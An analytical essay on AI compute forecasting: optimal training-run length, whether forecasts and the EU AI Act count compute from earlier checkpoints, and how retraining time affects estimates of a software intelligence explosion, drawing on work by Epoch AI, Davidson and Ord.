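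Much past progress could not be added to an existing model by training it further. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency up to 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from replacing recurrent networks, an older design, with transformers and from better balancing model size and training tokens. Further training can't turn a recurrent network into a transformer, though it can help a model that has seen too few tokens for its size. Developers still use transformers, so further training can probably bring a larger share of recent progress to an old model, but nobody can say precisely how much.

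The formula can be extended to allow for this. Let p be the rate of the improvements that a run can adopt along the way, and f the rate of those fixed at the start, including the price of the chips. Improvements of the first kind help only the training still to come, and the best length becomes

L = ln(1 + p/f) / p

The results below are unpublished calculations from the model. They use Epoch AI's 2025 rates for algorithms and chips and assume that the developer buys its chips at the start.

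| Share of algorithmic progress that a run can adopt along the way | Best run length |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6 months |
| Half | 10.9 months |
| Three-quarters | 13.0 months |
| All | 16.8 months |

If the readers' objection is right, the best run is longer, but its length is still limited. Even if a run could adopt every new method, the developer would do its early training with worse methods and would still be using the chips it bought on the first day. The limit would disappear only if new chips could also replace the old ones at no extra cost.

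The formula counts compute but ignores model size, and model size separately limits how far a developer should extend a run beyond its plan. Suppose a developer trains a compute-optimal model for three months, then continues on a cluster that grows fourfold a year, roughly the pace of Anthropic's spending. After about ten months in total, the model has trained on 4.9 times as many tokens as it had after the first three. From that point, according to Besiroglu's fit, training a new, larger model takes less compute to reach a lower loss than continuing the run. A developer that plans a ten-month run can avoid this by starting with a larger model.

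The limit therefore applies to a single planned run and doesn't determine how long a developer can keep using the parameters it produces. For example, Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training K2's parameters in a second run about as long as the first.

### How past runs compare with the formula

In 2023, students at Harvard working with Epoch AI researchers tested the formula against past training runs. They started with 746 runs but could use only 95, mainly because few developers had published how long their training took. With the growth rates they used, the formula gave limits of about 43, 10, 9 and 5.4 months for the four cases. The longest run in their data lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, so it exceeded only the shortest limit. Its length and its date, 2019, match OpenAI Five. If it was OpenAI Five, it did not meet the assumption behind the limit, because OpenAI kept altering it during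 training.

The formula did worse at explaining how developers choose the length of a run. If developers were trading training time against better chips, they would use recent chips, and longer runs would tend to use older ones. The average run instead used a chip model about two and a half years old, which roughly halved the compute per dollar. Within a given year, longer runs did not use worse chips than shorter ones, except in 2016, for which there were only four runs. The developers could have got more compute per dollar by training for longer.

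The students suggested two reasons. New generations of chips arrive every one or two years, so delaying a run that lasts a few weeks usually doesn't get a developer a better chip. Developers can also keep using or renting out their chips after a run, so buying them shortly before the deadline wastes much less money than the formula implies. People at EleutherAI told the students that they didn't plan around future hardware because it was too hard to predict.

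The students were more than 95% confident that the formula didn't describe past decisions, and 85% confident that it wouldn't describe future ones. They still found its limits plausible, and their own rough estimate, based on the longest past runs, was about six months for runs before 2030. Most of their data came from small models. They found the same patterns in runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, but that threshold is thousands of times below Chinchilla's compute, so this is little evidence about the largest developers, who would lose the most money by choosing the wrong length.

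Some later runs lasted longer. Epoch AI's table lists 272 days for DreamerV3, a DeepMind system that learned to play games, but it used so little compute that a single processor could have done the work. Among language models, the longest run was 180 days, for Falcon-180B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. That run took nearly twice as long as GPT-4's and used less than a fifth of the compute. A very long run may therefore mean that the developer had few chips, not that it had found the best length.

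Epoch AI's researchers now believe that when developers decide how long to train a model, they mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The researchers still expect training runs to be limited to about a year while chips and algorithms improve at recent rates.

The assumed run length can matter as much to a forecast as a year's growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes runs of two to nine months, and a given cluster delivers 4.5 times as much compute in nine months as in two. If the largest runs stay at about three months, a forecast that assumes nine overstates their compute threefold, unless developers use three times as many chips.

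## Whether compute forecasts should count earlier checkpoints

A forecaster can calculate the compute of the newest training run from its length and the number and speed of the chips. If that run starts from an earlier checkpoint, the model's total training compute also includes every earlier run in the chain. Published forecasts differ on whether they count this earlier compute, and some are ambiguous about it.

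### What published forecasts assume

The clearest statement is in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how investment in AI affects the economy. It uses a running total. If C_T is the effective compute of the largest training run and D is the effective compute that goes into training each year, then

dC_T/dt = D(t)

*GATE* adds all training compute to the largest run, and none of it expires. D counts each operation at the efficiency of the day it took place, so later improvements in methods don't raise the value of compute already used. Epoch AI's team calls this "continuous training" and defends it in two ways. First, budgets grow exponentially, so the latest additions dominate the total and it hardly matters whether developers train in one stream or in separate runs. Second, developers already train in many phases and release early checkpoints while training continues. The first defence holds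 only while budgets grow fast, but users of *GATE* can choose settings in which growth slows.

Epoch AI's forecast of the number of large models, by contrast, covers only models "involving a new training run". It projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) makes a similar forecast to 2028 from Epoch AI's data, so its counts depend on how that database treats reused models.

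Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy forecasts the effective compute "used in the largest training run". That phrase most naturally means a run from scratch, but it could also mean one that starts from an existing base model. Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030 in effect counts a single run on one set of chips.

### How much reuse can add

Suppose each new run uses G times as much effective compute as the one before, and suppose all the earlier compute stays useful. If the newest run counts as 1, the earlier ones add

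1/G + 1/G² + 1/G³ + … = 1/(G − 1)

*The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (Matthew Barnett, Epoch AI, 2023) already expressed this limit as a multiplier, G/(G − 1), where G is the yearly growth factor of effective compute. With compute growing 4.2 times a year and software improving too, Barnett estimated that effective compute was growing 10.5 times a year, which gives a multiplier of 1.1. If spending stayed fixed and only chips and software improved, effective compute would grow 3.3 times a year and the multiplier would be 1.4.

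Newer growth rates give similar results. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told podcast host Daniel Filan in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that training compute was growing by a factor of four to five each year and that algorithms needed about a third as much compute each year. The table assumes one training run a year and uses the upper figure for compute in its first row. The last column shows how long a developer starting from scratch every year would take to reach the same effective compute.

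| Compute growth a year | Efficiency growth a year | Most that reuse adds to the newest run | Lead over a developer that always starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 7% | 9 days |
| 2 times | 3 times | 20% | 5 weeks |
| None | 3 times | 50% | 4.4 months |
| None | 2 times | 100% | 12 months |
| None | 1.5 times | 200% | 2.7 years |
| None | None | No limit | Grows every year |

If compute grows at a steady rate, reusing earlier checkpoints multiplies the effective compute of every run by the same factor, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. A forecast that ignores reuse therefore has the right slope but is slightly too low. A forecast fitted to models that already benefited from reuse avoids this error, as long as the growth rate stays the same.

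Counting earlier checkpoints changes the slope of a compute forecast only when the growth rate changes. If compute grows fivefold a year for several years and then stops growing, while efficiency keeps tripling each year, the effective compute of a run trained from scratch triples each year. The running total, which includes earlier checkpoints, grows 3.8-fold in the first year after compute stops growing, 3.2-fold in the second and 3.1-fold in the third, then settles at threefold. Reusing checkpoints softens the slowdown for a year or two but can't prevent it.

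The lower rows of the table may matter more than they seem to. Epoch AI gives a range of two to six times a year for algorithmic progress, and even the bottom of that range may be too high if compute stops growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that efficiency gains depend on the scale of runs. If so, forecasts would depend heavily on how much of the old compute stays useful.

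The limit also depends on the time between runs, because G is the growth from one run to the next. At 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, a chain of runs gains at most 2% if the runs are 18 months apart, 35% if they are six months apart, and 103% if they are three months apart. Most of that last gain comes from training for longer than three months, which a developer could also do in one long run. *GATE* is the extreme case, with no gap between runs. At this growth rate, its running total equals about 4.4 months of training at the current pace, roughly twice what a fresh three-month run gets. The difference amounts to about three months of progress, which is small in a forecast that covers decades. But if compute is flat and efficiency triples each year, the three-month run gets a quarter of the running total, and the difference amounts to about 16 months of progress.

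### What reduces the gain

The limit assumes that an operation used to train an old model contributes as much to a new model as it did to the old one. Barnett's report for Epoch AI examines two ways of reusing a model, and in both the true gain is smaller than the limit.

In kickstarting, a new model learns from the old model's outputs early in its training. In the experiments that introduced the method, on game-playing systems, the new model reached the old one's level in as little as a tenth of the usual number of steps. If a share α of the old model's effective compute carries over each time, the gain from counting earlier checkpoints falls from 1/(G − 1) to α/(G − α). With α at one half, the gain is about 3% at 15-fold growth and 20% at threefold growth.

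In the second, the developer keeps the old parameters and adds new methods to them. The difficulty is that an old network can use only part of the progress made since its design. Language models based on attention, for example, learn better at large scale than the convolutional networks that some developers used before them, and a convolutional network keeps its handicap however long it trains. Barnett writes β for the fraction of the new methods' efficiency that the reused model gets. In the long run, his equations give

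effective compute with reuse / effective compute of a fresh run = β × G/(G − 1)

Reusing an old model is worthwhile only if β, the share of the benefit of new methods that it gets, is greater than 1 − 1/G, where G is the factor by which compute grows. At 15-fold growth, β must be more than 93%, because the old model adds only 7% extra compute to make up for the rest. The threshold falls to 67% at threefold growth and 50% at twofold growth, so reusing an imperfect model is more likely to be worthwhile when growth slows.

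Barnett warns that the handicap compounds over many generations. In these equations it levels off, because β is constant. His warning is more plausible if β falls, as it would if a developer kept one architecture while the best designs moved further away from it each year. Experiments on optimisers give some support for low values of β. When Zhao's team switched a heavily trained model to Muon for fine-tuning, the model got none of Muon's advantage.

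Liew and Kato's finding that heavily trained models learn more slowly from new text lowers the figure again. Only one effect raises it. A perfect enlargement of a compute-optimal model would save more compute than the original run took. If the new run used ten times the compute, the saving would be about 14% of that run instead of 10%. Shen's results suggest that real enlargements probably save less than that on long runs, so 1/(G − 1) is still a reasonable ceiling.

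### The error from assuming a fixed size

A forecaster can make a much larger mistake by assuming that all new compute goes into training a model of the same size on more tokens. The table converts the earlier fixed-size results, which rest on the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, into years of compute growth at five times a year.

| Compute, as a multiple of a compute-optimal run | Years of growth needed to afford it | Worth in a model of unchanged size | The same worth, in years of growth |
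|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 6.2 times | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 17 times | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 28 times | 2.1 |
| No limit | – | 42 times | 2.3 |

After 2.9 years, when compute has grown 100-fold, the fixed-size forecast is 1.1 years behind the balanced one. The gap keeps growing because the fixed-size forecast can never exceed the equivalent of 2.3 years of growth. The size of the error depends on the fit. With Hoffmann's unrounded constants, spending 100 times the compute on a model of unchanged size is equivalent to a balanced 26-fold increase, or 2.0 years of growth. The error also depends on what else improves. If efficiency also triples every year and the old model gets the full benefit, the shortfall at 100 times the compute is about eight months of the combined growth.

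Ignoring old checkpoints, by comparison, shifts a forecast by about nine days at these rates. As long as budgets grow quickly, forecasters should focus first on whether developers enlarge their models.

With flat budgets and no progress in methods, the relative importance of the two assumptions reverses. Suppose a developer spends one unit of compute a year and continues training the same model for four more years, for a total of five units. On the same fit, the model is worth about 3.9 units of well-split compute, so keeping its size fixed wastes little. A running total would overstate the model's effective compute by about a quarter. Assuming a fresh run every year would give one unit, an almost fourfold understatement.

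### How databases count a model built on another

Trends in training compute come mostly from Epoch AI's database, so how Epoch AI counts reused models affects nearly every forecast. According to its *Estimation*, a model's training compute includes the compute used to train any pre-trained base model it uses as a component. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Training counts as fine-tuning if the model's developers call it that, or if there is "unambiguous use of a pretrained model in a distinct phase of training".

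Counting a second training run as pre-training rather than fine-tuning can nearly double a model's compute entry. By the 6ND formula, using active parameters only, Kimi K2's pre-training took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the second run that produced K2.5 took about 2.9 × 10²⁴. K2.5's main entry is 3.0 × 10²⁴, the same as K2's, if the second run counts as fine-tuning, and 5.9 × 10²⁴ if it counts as pre-training. The choice makes almost no difference for DeepSeek V3.1, which added only 6% to V3's training tokens.

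Adding up entries can also double-count compute. An analyst who summed Moonshot's two models, with the base included in both, would overstate the company's total training compute by about 50%. To avoid double counting, Epoch AI removed separately fine-tuned models, such as Google's medical model Med-PaLM, from its comparison of Chinese and other developers. An analyst can do this only if the links between models are recorded. When Epoch AI published its description of the database, the database listed a base model for 709 of its 3,731 models, though many of the others probably don't have one.

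Each convention distorts the compute trend differently. If a derived model is recorded at its own release date with only its base model's compute, its point will be too low. GPT-5 came out 15 months after GPT-4o. If the two share a base and GPT-5 were recorded with GPT-4o's compute, it would sit a factor of about 7.5 below a trend that grows fivefold a year. Several such points would make compute growth seem to stall even though developers were using more.

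Leaving out reinforcement learning has a similar effect. If a developer's total training compute grows fivefold in a year while the share that goes to post-training rises from 1% to half, its pre-training compute grows only about 2.5-fold. A forecaster who tracked only pre-training compute would wrongly conclude that compute growth had slowed. Epoch AI's definition of fine-tuning, read literally, seems to include reinforcement learning on a finished base model, though the definition doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name.

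Estimates drawn from benchmark scores can err in the other direction. When a developer publishes little about a model, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute by comparing its scores with those of models whose compute Epoch AI knows. A model that improved through better post-training on an old base would then seem to have had a larger training run. For this reason Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1, which it thinks OpenAI probably built on a base at least as capable as GPT-4o. On models with known compute, the method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

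These errors are large compared with what reuse can add. Epoch AI's highest confidence label still allows for a threefold error in either direction. Even the choice of date matters more than reuse. Sevilla told Filan that Epoch AI dates models by their public release because it often doesn't know when training began. If compute grows fivefold a year, releasing a model one month later moves it as far from the trend line as a 14% change in its compute, twice the 7% that a whole chain of earlier models could add to its effective compute. But a consistent error does more harm than a random one, and the industry's turn towards reuse after 2024 could shift many points in the same direction.

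### How European regulators count it

Legal rules also need a convention for counting compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate that total. They aren't binding, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

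The European Commission counts a large pre-training run and anything the same developer later does to the model, before or after release, as one model. K2 and K2.5 would therefore be one model, and its compute would keep accumulating. A developer that starts a new model from existing parameters must also count the compute that went into them. For example, a developer that trained a base model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and continued training it with another 4 × 10²⁴ would pass the threshold, although neither run would do so alone.

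| | Epoch AI's data | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Compute behind parameters taken from an earlier model | In the total | In the total |
| Fine-tuning | In a separate column | In the total |
| Several releases by one developer on one base | One entry in the list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | One model |

In distillation, the compute that trained the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total, even when the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. The compute used to generate private training data does count, including for examples the developer discarded. So a developer that starts a new model from its old model's parameters must count the old training run, while one that trains the new model on text generated by the old one only has to add the compute used to generate that text. The two methods could produce equally capable models with very different official totals.

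If another company modifies a model, the Commission counts that company as the provider of a new one when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For further training at the same size, the threshold is a third more tokens. A second run like K2.5's, by an outside company, would easily exceed it, but an addition like DeepSeek's to V3 would not. The rule is easy to check, but compute is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. On Besiroglu's fit, a third more ordinary text lowers the excess loss of a compute-optimal model by only about 5%. The choice of text can change a model far more. Kakao raised Llama 3's score on Korean knowledge by about ten points with only 25 billion tokens.

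While compute grows fast, the rule about earlier parameters will rarely change whether a model crosses a threshold. If physical FLOP grows fivefold between generations, all the earlier models together add at most 25% to the newest run. That is less than the 30% error the European Commission allows in a developer's estimate. If runs stopped growing, each generation would add as much as the last, and a developer that kept reusing its parameters would eventually produce a model above any fixed threshold. A forecast of how many models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP would miss these models if it counted only the compute of new runs.

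### Forecasts that extrapolate capability

Some forecasters extend a trend in measured ability, such as the time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead of forecasting compute. They don't have to decide how developers will use their chips, because past scores already reflect whatever mixture of longer training, new base models and reused checkpoints produced them. But they assume that the mixture will stay productive.

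The data combine gradual gains from post-training an existing base model with jumps from new base models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains a new base every 18 months, which immediately adds nine points, and that post-training adds another 15 points before the next one. The long-run rate is 16 points a year. A forecaster who fits a line to the months between two new bases finds ten points a year, while one who measures from just before one jump to just after the next finds 22. Taking the best score from any company reduces this problem, since companies replace their bases at different times, but it can't smooth out a change that all of them make together, as with reasoning models after late 2024. Extrapolating OpenAI's gains from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would treat the one-time switch to long reasoning as if it happened every year.

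Extrapolating a capability trend also misses changes in its inputs, such as compute budgets leveling off. The compute-based projection by Whitfill and colleagues, which put month-long tasks four years later than the trend did, avoids this problem but again raises the question of which compute to count. If compute stopped growing and efficiency kept tripling each year, counting all the earlier compute would bring such a milestone forward by less than four months. If efficiency only doubled each year, the gain could reach about 11 months. Both figures are upper limits, and both are much shorter than the four-year delay.

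## Retraining time in forecasts of AI that improves AI

Some forecasters think that once AI systems can do AI research without human help, AI could keep improving quickly without more compute. Better AI would find better training methods, which would produce better AI. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

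One objection to forecasts of a software intelligence explosion is that a new training method doesn't improve any AI until someone trains a model with it. The largest training runs take about three months, and if every generation needs one, training time might limit how fast AI can improve. Tom Davidson examined this objection in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a research note he called rough. He concluded that retraining slows the explosion but doesn't stop it, though his two methods gave very different estimates of the slowdown.

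### Why five doublings become six

Davidson first estimates how many times software efficiency has to double before the pace of progress doubles. Each doubling of efficiency means the same result takes half the compute. Ignoring retraining, his median estimate is about five, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten. If it is five, the sixth doubling takes half as long as the first.

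With retraining, each generation takes two steps. The AI finds better methods, and then the developer trains a new model with them. The overall pace doubles only if both steps take half as long. Five software doublings halve the time for the first step. To halve the second, the developer uses one more doubling to train a model of the same quality with half as many operations, and so in half the time on the same chips, instead of training a better model.

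Retraining raises the number of doublings needed to double the pace of progress from five to six, so by this argument acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger if progress would otherwise accelerate very fast. If one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two.

This count leaves out the ideas that the sixth doubling uses up. That doubling doesn't make the AI researchers any better, but it still makes the next improvement harder to find. The size of this effect can be calculated from Davidson's figures if AI research labour grows in step with effective training compute, as it does in his spreadsheet, but his note doesn't include the calculation.

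Five doublings multiply the research labour by 32. If the pace of research only doubles, research must have become 16 times harder, or about 1.74 times harder with each doubling. After a sixth doubling, it is about 28 times harder than at the start. The labour is still only 32 times as large, because the developer used the sixth doubling to shorten training. Research is therefore only about 15% faster than at the start.

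When AI models must be retrained, doubling the pace of AI progress takes ten doublings of software efficiency if research becomes 256 times harder along the way. Nine of the doublings multiply research labour by 512, which is enough to double the speed of research despite the added difficulty, and the tenth halves the training time. Without retraining, five doublings would be enough. In general, retraining doubles the number of doublings needed.

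| Doublings needed without retraining | With retraining, by Davidson's count | With retraining, if every doubling makes research harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 20 |

The two counts agree only in the first row, where research never gets harder. Davidson's qualitative conclusion holds, since ten doublings still bring acceleration, but the slowdown in his central case looks closer to 100% than to 20%.

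### The spreadsheet

Davidson's second method is a pair of spreadsheets that start on the day AI fully automates AI research. The developer has just trained the first such AI with 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days and keeps using the same chips. In one spreadsheet, all of this compute goes to research, and every new method improves the AI immediately. In the other, half goes to research and half to further training.

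At the start, software efficiency doubles about once a month. Davidson calls this about ten times faster than today. It is about eight times faster than the rate implied by the 8.4-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated.

Both spreadsheets run until AI capability goes to infinity. Davidson expects real progress to reach some limit first, but the date is a convenient way to compare scenarios. The table shows his results in months.

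| Doublings needed to double the pace, without retraining | No retraining | Retraining, after a first run of 100 days | Retraining, after a first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes an intelligence explosion take about three times as long if training takes 100 days when the explosion begins, and about twice as long if it takes 30 days. Davidson concludes that in the 100-day case, an explosion within ten months is unlikely unless the other assumptions are extreme.

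He attributes the gap between his two methods to how suddenly automation arrives. In the spreadsheet, research speeds up by a large factor while training runs stay as long as they are today, whereas in the simple argument, research speeds up gradually and developers shorten their runs along the way. If efficiency doubles every month, the 1/g rule gives a best run length of about 44 days, so a developer that expected the speed-up would not still be training for 100 days.

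This explanation is correct but incomplete, because shorter runs alone don't close the gap. In the row for three doublings, the simple argument gives a slowdown of a third, while the spreadsheet with a 30-day run gives a factor of two. Adding the extra difficulty of research to the simple argument also gives a factor of two, so the two methods then agree fairly well. The 100-day run accounts for the rest of the gap.

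### Keeping the old training or starting again

The spreadsheet models continued training rather than retraining from scratch, despite the title of Davidson's note. It adds each day's new training to a running total, so the 10²⁹ FLOP of the first run counts for as long as the explosion lasts. It also applies each new method to the same model from the day the AI finds it.

Davidson gives the running total as 1.6 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP after 60 days, 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 days and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 200 days. He also writes that the total has grown 100-fold after 200 days, but the last figure is a 13-fold increase. The 13-fold figure is almost certainly right. The developer uses 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for training between day 100 and day 200, and a 100-fold total would require those operations to be about 200 times as efficient as those of the first run. After 60 days, training operations are only about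 four times as efficient.

Two equations reproduce the spreadsheet closely. They are a reconstruction from Davidson's description, for the case of three doublings. Let R be all the research done so far and C the running total of effective training compute, both set to 1 on the first day, with time in days:

dR/dt = C/60

dC/dt = 0.005 × R^1.5

The first equation means that the original AI would take 60 days to double the stock of research, and that better AI works proportionally faster. The second means that half of the chips add 0.5% of the original run each day, multiplied by the efficiency of current methods, R^1.5. Together, the equations give total training of 1.6, 2.6 and 13 times the original run after 60, 100 and 200 days. The total reaches 100 times the original only around day 285, and becomes infinite after about 15 months, compared with 16 months in the spreadsheet.

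Ege Erdil made a version of the spreadsheet in which developers have to train each new model from scratch. Davidson mentions this version but doesn't give its results. The reconstruction gives a rough idea of what such a rule does, though Erdil may have set up his version differently.

Suppose the developer still gives half its compute to training, fixes the methods when a run starts, and can use the new model only when the run ends. A run started on the first day would take 200 days just to match the existing model. The best plan is to do research for about 100 days and then start a run of a little over 80 days. In the long run, each new run is about 11% shorter than the last, and software efficiency doubles between one run and the next.

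| How new methods reach the AI | Months until capability goes to infinity, in the reconstruction |
|---|---|
| At once, with no retraining | 4 |
| Through further training of one model, as in the spreadsheet | 15 |
| Through new runs from scratch that can adopt new methods partway | 23 |
| Through new runs from scratch with methods fixed at the start | 30 |

Training from scratch takes about twice as long as the spreadsheet's running total, but progress still accelerates. Little of the delay comes from losing the old compute, because the original run makes up only 8% of the spreadsheet's total after 200 days, as the earlier bound on reuse would suggest when efficiency grows this fast. Most of the delay occurs because the AI doing the research stays the same until the next run ends, while in the spreadsheet it improves a little every day.

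The limit on training a model of fixed size also matters little here. Over 16 months, the developer's physical training compute grows to only about 3.4 times the original run, which is below the break-even of 4.9 times for a compute-optimal model. The weak point of the running total is its assumption that an old model can use every better method in full, because nearly all of the growth comes from better methods. If the AI researchers' best ideas are new architectures, or optimisers that work best from the first step, the last two rows of the table are better guides than the second row.

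### Gains that need no new base model

Other omissions make Davidson's estimates too slow. Developers can improve an AI system without pre-training, for example with better prompts, better tools or lower-precision arithmetic that makes the model cheaper to run. Davidson suggests that the spreadsheet without retraining suits these improvements, and perhaps fine-tuning. He doesn't combine progress with and without retraining in one spreadsheet, but notes that large gains from running efficiency and post-training could allow a very fast explosion.

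The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how much the AI can improve a single base model. To keep improving without a new one, it would have to find more gains after using up the easy ones, such as the switch to long reasoning. An explosion that began with improvements to the existing model and later needed new base models would probably start near the pace in the first row of the table, then slow down.

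Neither spreadsheet includes data, which both reinforcement learning and pre-training need. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that better software gets the same capability from less compute and less data, so the feedback doesn't depend on a growing quantity of data, though it does depend on better data. Developers now rely on people for high-quality data, selecting good text, paying experts for worked examples and building practice tasks from software that people wrote. An AI better than any expert would have to produce its own material of higher quality than anything that exists.

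Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not end it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce better data than human work. This argument is strong for tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as many in mathematics and programming, but weaker for other tasks.

### Whether better methods need more compute

Later work has paid more attention to whether progress would accelerate at all. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for progress to accelerate without growth in human labour or compute. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than one: how much training methods improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets when methods improve.

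Existing estimates imply that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after a rise of about 16 points since early 2025, which works out at 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening.

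Their model has no training time in it, so better methods raise capability immediately. By the doubling calculation above, leaving out training time shouldn't change the answer to their question. Retraining turns five doublings into ten, but it can't stop a loop from accelerating if it otherwise would. Because of retraining, though, an estimate of when acceleration would begin gives little information about how fast it would then go.

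A different assumption could reverse Davidson's conclusion. He takes it that better methods are just as useful in a small run as in a large one, which is why a developer can trade one doubling of efficiency for a shorter run. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that measured gains have depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

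capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better methods add nothing until compute grows.

In that world, retraining would block the explosion. A run half as long on the same chips uses half the compute, so capability would fall to a quarter, and no new method could make up for the loss. The truth is probably somewhere between this formula and Davidson's assumption. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because their compute kept growing. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for methods that don't favour large scale.

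### How short training can get

Davidson's argument also depends on training runs continuing to get shorter, and he warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers can't spread a run over enough chips. A run consists of many updates to the parameters, one after another. If a better method halves the operations by halving the number of updates, the run takes half the time. If it needs as many updates but less work in each, and the developer uses the same number of chips, each chip has less to compute per update and spends more of its time exchanging results. Faster pre-training also doesn't shorten testing or post-training.

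Ord (2026) centres his analysis on this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. In economists' equations, AI improves continuously, and faster-than-exponential growth usually reaches infinity on a definite date. Real AI improves in steps, and Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a definite date only if infinitely many steps fit into the time before it, so the steps have to shorten quickly enough for their total length to stay finite.

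If the first generation of AI takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations take two years in total. If they take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, so there is no date by which all of them are finished. If every generation takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many can finish by any given date, so growth can't become infinite by that date, however much each generation adds.

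A minimum training time would change Davidson's results less than this suggests. In the reconstruction with new runs from scratch, a 30-day minimum would first matter at about the eleventh run, roughly 22 months after the start, when software would be several thousand times as efficient as on the first day. An 80-day minimum would matter from the beginning. Even with that minimum, progress could keep accelerating, because each run could improve on the last by a larger factor.

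Ord expects milder growth, which speeds up as AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth would settle into a fast exponential and later level off as AI approaches some limit. He adds that even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

He also warns that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth will explode, and suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. These reports would help to distinguish between Davidson's two scenarios by showing whether training runs were already getting shorter as AI took over more of the research.
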